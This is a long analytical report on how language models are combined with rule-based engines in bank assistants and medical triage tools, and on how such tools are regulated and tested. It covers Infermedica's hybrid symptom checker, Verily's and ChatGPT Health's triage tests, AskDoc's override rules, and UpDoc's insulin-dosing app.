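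The agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, numbered SR 26-2, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes deterministic rule-based software with no such theories behind it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the agencies narrowed the definition to cover fewer systems. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but applies the guidance's principles to other kinds of AI models.

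These definitions give odd results for bank assistants. Erica's fixed workflows fall outside the guidance because they are rules, while its classifier probably falls inside because it is statistical. Fargo's Gemini model does much the same job as the classifier, but on a literal reading it falls outside because it is generative. EricaAssist's generated advice falls outside too. A bank could therefore move the classifier's job outside the guidance by giving it to a model that is harder to validate.

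The practical effect is smaller than this suggests, because the new guidance is not enforceable. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it, though unsafe practices can still lead to action. It also calls for banks to choose suitable controls for tools it doesn't cover. Wells Fargo could sensibly apply the guidance's advice on vendor models to Gemini anyway. That advice is to understand the product's design and performance and keep monitoring its accuracy, even if the vendor won't reveal its code or data.

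Still, supervisors had withdrawn the old guidance without saying what banks should do about generative systems. An article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers had to resolve many of the concerns themselves. The agencies said in April that they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. In June, The Daily Record (2026) reported that the agencies were still trying to assess how banks were coping with rapidly changing models.

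Six and a half months after the new guidance, the OCC filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence.) The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and covers customer service among other uses. Its sixteen components include testing, human control, vendor risk and performance monitoring.

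The framework ranks systems by what could happen if they fail, how much they do on their own and how closely people oversee them, and gives little weight to how sophisticated they are. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This seems a better way to sort bank assistants than asking whether they contain a language model. By these criteria, Erica's payment workflow deserves close attention even though it generates no text, but the confirmation screen is a good reason to worry less. EricaAssist is harder to place because, although it can't move money, its suggestions can reach a client within seconds if the employee repeats them.

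According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner who reads the framework might well ask Bank of America how often Erica misreads a request, or how many of EricaAssist's mistakes the bank's staff catch, but the framework doesn't require the bank to have an answer.

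## Infermedica: a language model in front of a Bayesian triage engine

Infermedica, a Polish company, sells software that asks patients about their symptoms and advises how urgently they need care. In April 2025 it launched Conversational Triage, which lets patients describe their problem to a language model in their own words. The company's older engine still decides what to ask next and how urgent the case is. Wells Fargo divides the work in much the same way, but a patient is less likely than a bank customer to notice when the model misreads a message. Someone with heart trouble who gets advice to rest at home may believe it.

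### How the engine reasons

A Bayesian symptom checker keeps a running estimate of how probable each condition is. It starts from how common the conditions are in people of the patient's age and sex, and revises the estimates after every answer. For any two conditions, the revision is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of people with the first condition who have a given symptom, divided by the share of people with the second condition who have that symptom.

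Suppose a 58-year-old man has a burning pain in his chest, and there are only two possible explanations: angina, in which the heart muscle gets too little blood, and acid reflux. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Reflux is nine times as likely at the outset, so the odds of angina to reflux are 1:9, which makes the probability of angina 10%. Pain that comes on with exertion occurs in 80% of people with angina and 10% of people with reflux. If the man has this symptom, the odds become

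1/9 × 0.8/0.1 = 8/9

and the probability of angina rises to 8/17, or 47%. If he doesn't have it, the ratio is 0.2/0.9, the odds fall to 2/81, and the probability drops to 2.4%. If he doesn't know, it stays at 10%.

A triage engine can use the same arithmetic to choose its questions. A common method is to ask the question that would reduce uncertainty most, on average, across its possible answers. Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The man's case starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and asking about exertion would remove 0.16 of them on average. Asking about a symptom found in 60% of people with angina and 40% of people with reflux would remove only 0.01, and asking about one equally common in both would remove none.

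Infermedica's engine does this kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. The company's *World-class medical inference engine* describes modified Bayesian networks covering more than 900 conditions, 1,800 symptoms and 340 risk factors, with no fixed order of questions. Its developer guide, *Diagnosis*, describes the interview as a loop. An app sends the engine the patient's age, sex and coded evidence, each item marked present, absent or unknown. The engine returns a ranking of conditions, the next question, and a warning if the evidence suggests an emergency. It also recommends when to stop, based partly on how many questions the patient has answered and how confident the ranking is.

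A ranking doesn't show how urgent a case is, because an unlikely heart attack deserves more attention than a probable cold. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (2018) describes how software from Babylon, another maker of symptom checkers, dealt with this by combining the likelihood of each disease with the harm it could do under each possible triage decision. Fixed rules then set the advice for certain combinations of "red-flag" symptoms, whatever the probable cause. Infermedica's certified platform sorts patients into five levels: self-care, a doctor's appointment, a doctor within 24 hours, an emergency department, or an ambulance.

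Testing every path was already infeasible for an engine of this size, as it was for large scripts. But Infermedica describes its engine as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs still produce the same result, and its doctors can find and correct a faulty link between a symptom and a condition. The company also has a form of change control. In August 2024, for example, it told developers that a new version would not change any triage results or rankings.

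Outsiders can trace less of the engine's reasoning than Infermedica can. To prevent reverse-engineering, the company limits the engine's output to 20 conditions, or to one if the evidence list has fewer than three items.

### Adding the language model

Infermedica's founder, Piotr Orzechowski, set out the plan for the hybrid in *Moving towards clinically validated Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), a few weeks before the hybrid launched. He wanted language models to handle the conversation and the Bayesian engine to control the clinical logic. A third component, the orchestrator, decides which model to use at each point.

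Suppose the man with chest pain types, "Burning feeling in my chest. Comes on when I walk uphill, goes off when I sit down." The language model should turn this into two codes, chest pain and chest pain on exertion, both marked present. The engine updates its probabilities and picks a question, which the model rewrites in conversational language. The man can add something he forgot, correct an earlier answer or ask what a question means. When the engine has enough information, it sets the level of urgency.

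The model therefore does more than the one in Fargo, which never writes to customers. Closed output no longer applies to the wording of the conversation, and rewording a question can change its meaning. If the engine's question is about pain on exertion and the model writes "Does it hurt when you move?", the man might think of twisting his body and answer no. The software would then record "no" as his answer to the question about exertion.

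Infermedica's rival Mediktor recommends a similar division of labour. Its *LLM integration in digital triage* (2025) says the model may make the engine's content more conversational but must not change its clinical meaning. That is the right aim, but a developer still has to test whether the model preserves the meaning. It would be safer to keep the doctors' wording for the questions that most affect urgency and let the model write only the sentences around them.

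### The company's test

Infermedica's *Launching Conversational Triage* reports that, in a test on 120 vignettes, the hybrid performed about as well as Symptomate, the company's existing symptom checker. OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested for comparison, had lower overall triage accuracy than the hybrid and over-triaged 10 percentage points more often. It asked an average of 7.1 questions, compared with 18.0 for the hybrid.

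The match with Symptomate is encouraging because it suggests that the language model didn't badly damage the information reaching the engine. But 120 vignettes are too few to rule out a moderate loss. If the hybrid chose the right level of care in 70% of them, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about eight points either way. The launch post also doesn't give either system's accuracy. Matching another symptom checker could mean high or low accuracy, since *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports a wide range.

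Ten percentage points is 12 of the 120 vignettes. The post describes the hybrid as better balanced between over-triage and under-triage, but gives no under-triage rate for either system. This matters because a system can reduce over-triage simply by being less cautious. Even if the hybrid had under-triaged none of the 120 cases, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its under-triage rate at 2.5%.

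The comparison with GPT-4o is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has released several newer models. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, a later OpenAI product, under-triaged 52% of emergencies, which is a different and more dangerous problem than GPT-4o's. Nobody appears to have published a newer or independent test of Infermedica's hybrid, so how it compares with current models is unknown.

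Infermedica argues that GPT-4o's short interviews risked missing important details. This is plausible, but users may leave a long interview before they get advice. The company began a usability study in November 2024, and more than 17,000 people had taken part by the launch. Nearly 60% of users completed their interviews with the latest version, which Infermedica considers typical of its symptom checkers. Letting users chat in ordinary language had apparently not raised the completion rate much.

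The study was useful for finding awkward questions and unfamiliar ways of describing symptoms. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because there is no agreed right answer for most users of a symptom checker. To measure accuracy, the company would have needed doctors to assess a sample of users or follow up on what happened to them.

### From words to codes

Kuźnicka (2024) warns in *Instructions for Use Infermedica Medical Guidance Platform* that accurate results depend on detailed and truthful answers. In the hybrid, accuracy also depends on the language model recording those answers correctly.

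Suppose the engine in the invented example advises seeing a doctor within 24 hours if the probability of angina is above 30%, booking an ordinary appointment if it is between 5% and 30%, and self-care if it is below 5%. The man has said that his pain comes on when he walks uphill, but the advice he gets depends on what the model does with that sentence.

| What the model records about exertion | Probability of angina | Advice |
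|---|---|---|
| Present | 47% | Doctor within 24 hours |
| Nothing | 10% | Ordinary appointment |
| Absent | 2.4% | Self-care |

The engine's arithmetic is correct in every row, but its guarantees apply only to the evidence it receives. Similarly, a fixed insulin-dosing rule will give the wrong dose if the blood-sugar reading was misheard, even if the calculation is correct.

Recording the symptom as absent is worse than leaving it out. If the model leaves it out, the engine may well ask about exertion later and recover, because the question is still unanswered and valuable. Recording the symptom as absent answers that question, so there is no reason for the engine to ask it. A test of the model should therefore count these errors separately.

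Infermedica had to deal with errors in coding symptoms before it used large language models. Infermedica's *NLP* describes an older program that finds symptoms in free text. It can read "i feel smoach pain but no couoghing today" as stomach pain present and cough absent. It can also read "it gets worse with exercise" as chest pain on exertion, if the app passes it the patient's earlier report of chest pain. But the program has no code for a bruised leg, so it records only a bruise, and its spelling correction occasionally turns an uncommon word into the wrong symptom. The company acknowledges that it can't guarantee complete accuracy.

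A large language model probably handles misspellings and context better, but it may also be more likely to fill gaps with plausible details. If a patient says his chest feels tight and he is worn out, the model might add shortness of breath because the three often go together. That mistake would probably lead to over-triage, but assuming a harmless cause could lead to under-triage.

Patients also make coding errors. Someone using a form might search for "stomach ache" when the pain is in the chest. Patients who write freely to a language model without an engine can leave out facts they don't know are important. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji warns that language models do well with cases in the classic medical format but may be unsafe with unstructured or incomplete information. This is a good argument for the hybrid, because the engine asks for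 missing facts.

Nurses do the coding on Australia's national helpline, run by the government-funded service Healthdirect. Healthdirect Australia's *Quality and safety of Healthdirect’s triage service statement* reports that the service tested a shortlist of engines with researchers at Macquarie University and chose Infermedica's. It piloted the engine with nurses in one state in 2022, extended it nationally in 2023, and later added it to an online symptom checker. A nurse who hears "burning" can ask exactly where it hurts. The helpline's experience is therefore good evidence about how the engine works with a nurse, but provides little evidence about how well a language model would do the nurse's part.

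### Checks on the coding

The simplest check is to read the symptoms back to the patient. Infermedica advises developers who use the older text-reading program on three cases. If the program's interpretation is certain, the app should state the symptoms and move on. If it is uncertain, the app should ask the patient to confirm the symptoms and discard them if the patient says no. If the program finds no symptoms, the app should ask the patient to use simpler words.

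Reading symptoms back to the patient should catch most invented ones, but it is less likely to catch missing ones. If the app asks the man to confirm "chest pain", he will say yes, because he does have chest pain. Infermedica also recommends asking whether there is anything to add, which helps, though a patient who has already mentioned the hill may see no need to repeat it. When the program is wrong but has high confidence, the patient sees the mistaken result but isn't asked to confirm it.

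Red-flag questions provide a second check. Infermedica's *Endpoints that improve user experience and interview accuracy* describes a screen of alarming symptoms, which the software selects because the patient's existing evidence could point to a life-threatening condition. If patients tick boxes on this screen, their answers can reach the engine without the language model interpreting them. But companies that build their own apps on the engine can omit the screen. The symptoms it lists also depend on what the software has already recorded, so if the model codes the man's burning sensation as stomach pain, the screen may list the wrong danger signs.

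Healthdirect's service checks for life-threatening emergencies before it collects other symptoms. A hybrid could do the same by showing every patient a short, mandatory list of emergency symptoms, whatever they have typed. Safe fallback would then not depend on the model for the symptoms on the list. The list would also lengthen an interview that about four in ten people already abandon, and some patients would click past it without reading. I think the extra screen is worth it because it covers cases in which a coding error could kill someone.

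Infermedica could also measure coding errors directly. Clinicians could read a random sample of conversations and code the symptoms themselves, without seeing the model's codes. The company could then run both sets of codes through the same version of the engine. Since the engine is deterministic, any difference in advice would come from the coding. The most useful result would be how often the model's codes led to less urgent advice than the clinicians' codes, because many coding errors, such as confusing two kinds of sore throat, may make no difference to the patient. The sample should include extra conversations about chest pain, breathlessness and other possible emergencies, for the same reason that a therapy app needs a separate sample of suicidal users.

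No standard method seems to require such a test. *Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025) concluded that systematic approaches to showing these systems are safe remained underdeveloped.

### Why certification did not carry over

European Union law divides medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Manufacturers of ordinary Class I devices declare compliance themselves. The higher classes also require the involvement of a notified body (BSI, 2025), an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. A device that passes can carry the CE mark.

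Symptomate was a Class I device when Infermedica compared it with the hybrid. The company called Symptomate certified, but Class I suggests less outside scrutiny than that word might imply. Infermedica had sold its older triage products in Class I since 2018, under rules that the EU has since replaced, and a transition period lets the company keep selling them until the end of 2028. The hybrid was new, and the company aimed to certify it in Class IIb under the current rules. Until then, people in the EU could use it only by joining the usability study.

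In September 2025 Infermedica announced a Class IIb certificate for its Medical Guidance Platform, which combines triage with tools for collecting medical histories and following up patients. *How we achieved MDR IIb certification* (Kuznicka, 2025) described the evidence as a literature review, internal tests, two retrospective studies and a comparison with similar devices. The company also had a library of more than 10,000 test cases, and it didn't need a new prospective trial. It left some functions out of the application to avoid a heavier regulatory burden.

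That certificate covers the version in which patients fill in a form. Infermedica's rules for clients tie certification closely to a particular product. A client that customises the certified platform must submit its version to Infermedica for a full check, and the notified body must then approve it as a variant. A client that builds its own app on the bare engine can't use Infermedica's certificate. Adding a language model changes how symptoms enter the engine and how patients receive its questions, so the hybrid presumably needs to be checked and approved too.

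The results from the 10,000 test cases should still apply if the hybrid runs the same version of the engine, because they show how the engine responds to coded symptoms. They don't show whether a patient's words produced the right codes, or whether the model preserved the meaning of the questions. Infermedica could therefore focus its new tests on those two steps and run a smaller test of the complete system with real patients.

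Certification has taken longer than the company hoped. In March 2025, Orzechowski was aiming for a certified product that year. In *Infermedica 2025*, from January 2026, Orzechowski (2026) hoped to complete the hybrid's certification that year. In November 2026, Infermedica's *Clinical AI Triage* page still said that the chat and voice versions had no CE mark and were being assessed. The page's opening line describes the triage product as certified, and the exception appears just below, so a hospital choosing the chat version would need to read beyond that line to learn that it isn't yet certified.

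Healthdirect Australia's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* (2026) announced a proof of concept for a looser combination, which would connect Infermedica's engine to ChatGPT. If a user mentioned a grazed cheek after a fall and tagged Healthdirect, ChatGPT would ask questions drawn from the engine to check for concussion before giving advice on the wound. The user could switch to a nurse at any point.

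This gives the developers less control than Infermedica has over its own chat product. Healthdirect Australia acknowledges that it can't control the whole experience inside another company's assistant, and that ChatGPT might confidently state something false or tell users what they want to hear. Even if the engine correctly advises emergency care, ChatGPT could soften the advice when a frightened user asks whether they can wait until morning. Healthdirect planned to start with an invited group and use the group's experience to design safeguards before any wider release.

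## Language models that triage without an engine

In Infermedica's chat product, a language model collects the symptoms and an engine decides how urgent they are. Other developers let the model make that decision. Verily, a US health technology company, did so in its Personal Health Assistant and tested the app on 772 invented cases. The app recommended the right level of care in about 84% of them, but it missed 28 of 406 urgent cases, which exceeded the company's own limit. Developers still use rules written in advance. Verily used nurses' telephone protocols to build its test cases, and a small research system called AskDoc lets fixed rules override its model.

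### How Verily made its cases

The Personal Health Assistant asks adults about their symptoms and recommends immediate care, a non-urgent appointment, or self-care at home. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a test of the app in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*. They froze the app, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, before the test began.

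The cases came from a handbook, Briggs' *Telephone Triage Protocols for Nurses*. Verily's staff broke the protocols' logic into templates for different symptoms and levels of urgency, then used a language model to help turn each template into many patients. For example, a protocol might call for emergency care when a headache comes with weakness on one side of the body. From that template, the staff could produce a retired teacher with high blood pressure and a young cook with a history of migraine, who describe the weakness in different words. They made 800 cases, of which 400 were urgent under the protocols, 300 were non-urgent and 100 were suitable for self-care. Removing duplicates and two patients under 18 left 772.

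Another program simulated the patient. It had the whole case but revealed details only when the app asked for them, so the app could fail by asking the wrong questions or by misjudging the answers.

Doctors, rather than the protocols, determined the correct answers. Verily assigned each case to five doctors, who didn't see the app's advice, and at least three of them rated it. They read the full case as well as the conversation, so they could recognise an emergency that the app had never asked about. The most common rating became the correct one, and ties went to the more urgent level. The doctors sometimes overruled the handbook. At least 72 of the cases it rated as self-care remained in the final set, but the doctors gave only 59 cases that rating.

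### What the app missed

Verily had set three limits in advance. For the app to pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, not just the measured rate, had to fall below the limit. The app could miss at most 11 of the 406 urgent cases.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case under-triaged | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6 to 9.8) | 5% |
| Non-urgent case under-triaged | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2 to 23.2) | 15% |
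| Case over-triaged | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0 to 14.7) | 30% |

In 27 of the 28 missed urgent cases, the app recommended a non-urgent appointment, and in the remaining case it recommended self-care. A non-urgent appointment may come too late to be much help to someone having a stroke.

The doctors were unanimous about 312 of the urgent cases, and the app missed only three of those. It missed 25 of the 94 on which they disagreed, more than a quarter. Some of the disputed cases may not have been emergencies. But when Patwardhan and colleagues assigned ties to the less urgent level instead, the miss rate fell only to 5.6%, and the app still failed. People with ambiguous symptoms also have the most reason to consult an app, since someone with an obvious emergency can call an ambulance.

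It is unclear whether the older tools were any safer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reports under-triage rates of 2% to 17.2% for its rule-based and decision-tree tools. Verily's app under-triaged 84 of 770 cases, or 10.9%, within that range. But the studies in the review defined under-triage differently, and they involved real patients, whereas Verily's test did not.

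Verily paid for the study, and all its authors were employees with equity in the company. This conflict of interest matters less than usual because they reported missing two of their three targets. They call for further work on the app and a study with real users before broader use.

### What protocol cases leave out

A case built from a protocol starts with a complaint the protocol covers, and it usually contains the detail that determines how urgent the complaint is. Real patients may have a complaint that no protocol covers, and they may leave out that detail. Verily's quality check probably made the cases even less like real patients. An independent doctor reviewed 200 of the cases to confirm that they were clear, free of gross inconsistencies and detailed enough to support a level of care. This makes scoring possible but favours patients who explain themselves well. The app also received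 a summary of a medical visit in the past year for every patient, which many healthy 25-year-olds could not provide.

*ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers each question in a Schmitt–Thompson protocol and a fixed rule then picks the most urgent level with a "yes". The system chose the right one of 14 levels in 95% of 566 scenarios that the protocols' publisher had written, each to test one question in one protocol. On two sets of vignettes from elsewhere, accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinical experts judged that many of these vignettes lacked details the protocols needed, so a nurse would have had to ask for them. The system couldn't ask, and it treated anything unmentioned as absent.

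Verily's test is less circular than that one because its app doesn't work through the protocols and doctors supplied the right answers. The test also let the app ask questions. But the handbook still determined which situations came up.

Noora Health, a non-profit that supports new and expectant mothers in India, has tested its triage on real messages. Its nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month on WhatsApp and use software to pick out emergencies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia et al., 2026) describes the current version, in which a language model matches each message to a list of 184 symptoms and clinicians' rules decide whether it is an emergency. One woman wrote that her operation date had passed and she had completed nine months. She was overdue, which the clinicians count as an emergency. The list had no entry for being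 overdue, so no rule applied, and a test built from the rules would not have included her message.

The same work suggests that a model benefits from having the rules. In an earlier version, the model had only a list of danger signs and caught 56.5% of the emergencies in 427 real messages. When the team replaced the list with the clinicians' detailed rules and left the decision to the model, it caught 83.7%.

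Patients may also begin with the wrong complaint. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models' triage did not improve with evidence that emerged after the patient's opening complaint. This could be dangerous for a man who starts with indigestion and mentions his aching arm five messages later. Verily included cases whose urgency became clear only through questioning but didn't report results for them separately.

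Other problems come from the product itself. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* describes a rule-based app that walk-in emergency patients used. Its pain slider started at the midpoint, and some patients may have left it there, which may have inflated over-triage. A simulated patient in a text conversation can't leave a slider at its default setting.

Real cases are harder to score because they have no agreed answers. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each level of care instead of writing a reply. The best results were 72.1% accuracy on synthetic cases and 56.1% agreement with an existing algorithm on real ones. These figures aren't directly comparable because the algorithm could be wrong. Bontrup concludes that such models should not replace triage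 engines but could shorten the interview by identifying some emergencies early.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52%

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and researchers at Mount Sinai in New York and elsewhere began testing it two days later. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the system under-triaged 52% of emergencies, the result that attracted most attention.

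The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on misleading reassurance or alarm, producing 960 responses. Three doctors set the right answers on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

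Only four vignettes had the emergency department as their single right answer. They covered a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood. The 52% means that ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses. Of those 33, 28 concerned asthma and 5 concerned ketoacidosis, for which the rate was 5 in 32, or 16%. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it under-triaged the patient in none of 128 responses. Pooling all six conditions would give 33 of 192, or 17%. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers picked. Also, 16 variants of one vignette provide much less evidence than 16 independent trials.

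The study is more useful as evidence of a particular weakness in ChatGPT Health, whose explanations mentioned the warning signs and then discounted them. In the asthma case, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but treated his still being able to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson said the product was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, according to Medical Economics, and that only a limited number of users had access to it. Healthcare Brew (2026) also quoted an OpenAI news release saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The disclaimer is a weak defence, because people with chest pain will ask anyway. The point about follow-up questions is better, because the researchers' prompt required the model to choose one of four letters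 even if it would normally ask for more information.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) later tested how much the format mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they gave the same vignettes to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not to ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the team rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate was 50%. When the models had to choose a letter for the same rewritten cases, it was 21%.

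Every free answer that counted as a miss was classed as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many were more cautious than that category suggests. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A doctor who audited a sample of the answers also disagreed that the asthma case had to be an emergency.

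So 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in ordinary use. But the results don't fully support OpenAI's objection either, because free answers scored worst and nobody knows how those conversations would have ended. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment. Verily did something similar with simulated patients, so its 6.9% is a more realistic kind of measurement, although for a different product and different cases.

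The January result is also becoming outdated, as ChatGPT Health then ran on a version of GPT-5-mini. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI said its new free default model performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are imprecise because each is based on only 50 high-risk responses, but they suggest that newer models still miss emergencies.

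One of the Mount Sinai findings doesn't depend on the answer format. ChatGPT Health can show a banner linking to the 988 suicide line. In a case where a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Laboratory results have no bearing on whether a suicidal man should see a helpline number, and a fixed rule could have triggered the banner regardless of them.

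### Rules that can only raise urgency

AskDoc has rules of this kind for physical symptoms. Madhav and Rajagopalan (2026), in *System Architecture and Prospective Evaluation Protocol of AskDoc*, describe a phone app that combines GPT-4o-mini with 117 symptom patterns. If the patient reports a danger sign and the model's rating conflicts with the rules, the more urgent rating prevails:

final urgency = max(model's urgency, rule's urgency)

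The published test covered 20 cases, some of them scripted. The rules alone gave the right level of care in 12, and the rules and model together in 13. Under-triage fell from two cases to one and over-triage from three to two. These counts don't add up to 20 in either condition. Madhav and Rajagopalan did not test the model without the rules, so the study can't show what the override contributed.

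Since over-triage fell, the override must apply only to some rules, presumably those for danger signs. If the system always used the higher rating, the model could never lower a rating that the rules had set too high.

Madhav and Rajagopalan emphasise that neither version missed a danger sign. Even if all 20 cases had contained one, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the miss rate at 15%. The study also excluded people with emergency symptoms at enrolment, so the cases may have contained few danger signs.

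As a larger example, suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 labelled cases, 100 of them emergencies. The model misses 10 emergencies and sends 90 of the other 900 patients to emergency care. The developer then adds an override based on a list of danger signs, which appear in 60 of the emergencies and 120 of the other cases. Four of the 10 missed emergencies include a listed sign, so the override catches them. The model had already sent 40 of the 120 non-emergency patients with a listed sign to emergency care, so the override adds 80 false alarms.

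| What sets the urgency | Emergencies missed, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 90 |
| Model, with rules that can only raise urgency | 6 | 170 |
| Rules alone | 40 | 120 |

The override never lowers a rating, so it can't cause a new miss. It can't help the six remaining patients, because they have no listed sign. The last row shows what would happen if the rules could also lower urgency whenever they found no danger sign. The model catches 34 of the 40 emergencies with no listed sign, and the rules would cancel all 34 warnings.

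Catching four more emergencies causes 80 false alarms, or 20 for each. Over-triage fills emergency departments, and users who get too many false alarms may stop believing the app. The ratio depends on how common emergencies are. If only 1% of users had one, the same rules would cause about 220 false alarms for each extra emergency they caught. In Verily's test set, where more than half the cases were urgent, they would cause about two. Verily needed many urgent cases to measure misses precisely, but a set like that would make an override appear to cause far fewer false alarms per extra emergency caught than it would in use.

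Developers can't easily count false alarms after release. Noora Health's nurses marked 17.8% of the current system's emergency flags as unnecessary, while clinicians who labelled the test messages disagreed with 38% of its flags. Emergencies were probably rarer in everyday traffic than in the test, so false alarms should have made up a larger share of the flags. The nurses may therefore have left many false alarms uncorrected. Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses label messages under time pressure.

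As with Infermedica's engine, the rules can fail if a language model misreads a patient's free text. Here the same misreading can also distort the model's own rating. The example's count of four rescued emergencies is based on the assumption that this never happens.

Rules for well-known emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis, which developers will naturally write first, would have added nothing in the ChatGPT Health test, because the model under-triaged none of those cases. A rule that sent anyone with asthma to the emergency department after four unsuccessful doses from a rescue inhaler would have prevented all 28 asthma misses. But if the auditing doctor was right about that case, the rule would over-triage every similar patient. Clinicians would have to settle that disagreement before anyone could write the rule.

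## UpDoc: conversation around a fixed insulin-dosing algorithm

UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, uses a language model for conversation and a fixed algorithm to calculate each insulin dose from rules set by the patient's clinician. In AskDoc, by contrast, a language model made the decision and rules could override it. The FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025 without a clinical study. UpDoc's design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but the algorithm can still raise a dose dangerously if the app records the wrong blood-sugar reading.

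### The Stanford trial

Basal insulin is long-acting insulin that many people with type 2 diabetes take once a day. Finding the right dose takes a series of small adjustments, called titration, guided by blood-sugar readings before breakfast. In ordinary care these adjustments usually happen at clinic visits three to six months apart, so many patients spend a long time on too little insulin.

*Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a voice assistant that adjusted insulin doses at home. The trial randomly assigned 32 adults from four Stanford clinics to the assistant or to usual care for eight weeks. Clinicians first chose each patient's starting dose, target range and rules for changing the dose. Every day, the patient told an Amazon smart speaker their latest blood sugar reading and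 whether they had taken their insulin. The conversation took about two minutes and ended with dosing instructions. People in usual care got an online log and a speaker that reminded them to fill it in.

| Measure | Voice assistant (16 people) | Usual care (16 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to reach target blood sugar | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| At target after eight weeks | 13 (81%) | 4 (25%) |
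| Insulin taken, by patients' own reports | 83% | 50% |
| Average change in fasting blood sugar (mg/dL) | −46 | +23 |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The most likely explanation for the benefit is that the assistant changed doses more than four times as often as usual care did. A phone app with the same rules might have worked equally well, but the trial didn't test one. Blood sugar also rose in the usual-care group, which made the assistant look better. The difference in insulin taken is less certain, because a gap in someone's log could mean a missed dose or a missed entry.

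Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. With no episodes among 16 users, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would have one within eight weeks is 17%, found by solving (1 − p)¹⁶ = 0.05.

The assistant used no language model. It ran on Amazon's Alexa platform, and Nayak and colleagues call it "rules based and deterministic". They had finished recruiting before ChatGPT appeared. They don't report how often the speaker recorded a reading incorrectly. Such errors could have affected the results as well as the doses, because most of the blood-sugar data came from what patients told the speaker.

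The language models came after the trial. Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) reports that the trial's leaders founded UpDoc three months after the trial ended. In January 2024 the company said its conversations used several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's MedLM (Fox, *UpDoc to develop conversational, assistant-directed AI providers*). The company presented the Stanford results as a trial of its own platform. It also said patients had needed fewer doctor's visits to get their diabetes under control, although both groups in the trial averaged 1.3 visits.

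Sharif Vakili, UpDoc's chief executive and one of the trial's authors, has since described the trial more carefully. In Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?*, he said that it tested a research system that wasn't yet UpDoc. The trial is therefore only partial evidence for UpDoc. It supports frequent, rule-based titration, but it can't show how accurately a language model records what patients say.

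### What the FDA cleared

According to the summary that the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, UpDoc consists of a web portal for clinicians, a phone app for patients, and a cloud service. The cloud service has a conversational part, called the UpDoc Agent, and a separate clinical part.

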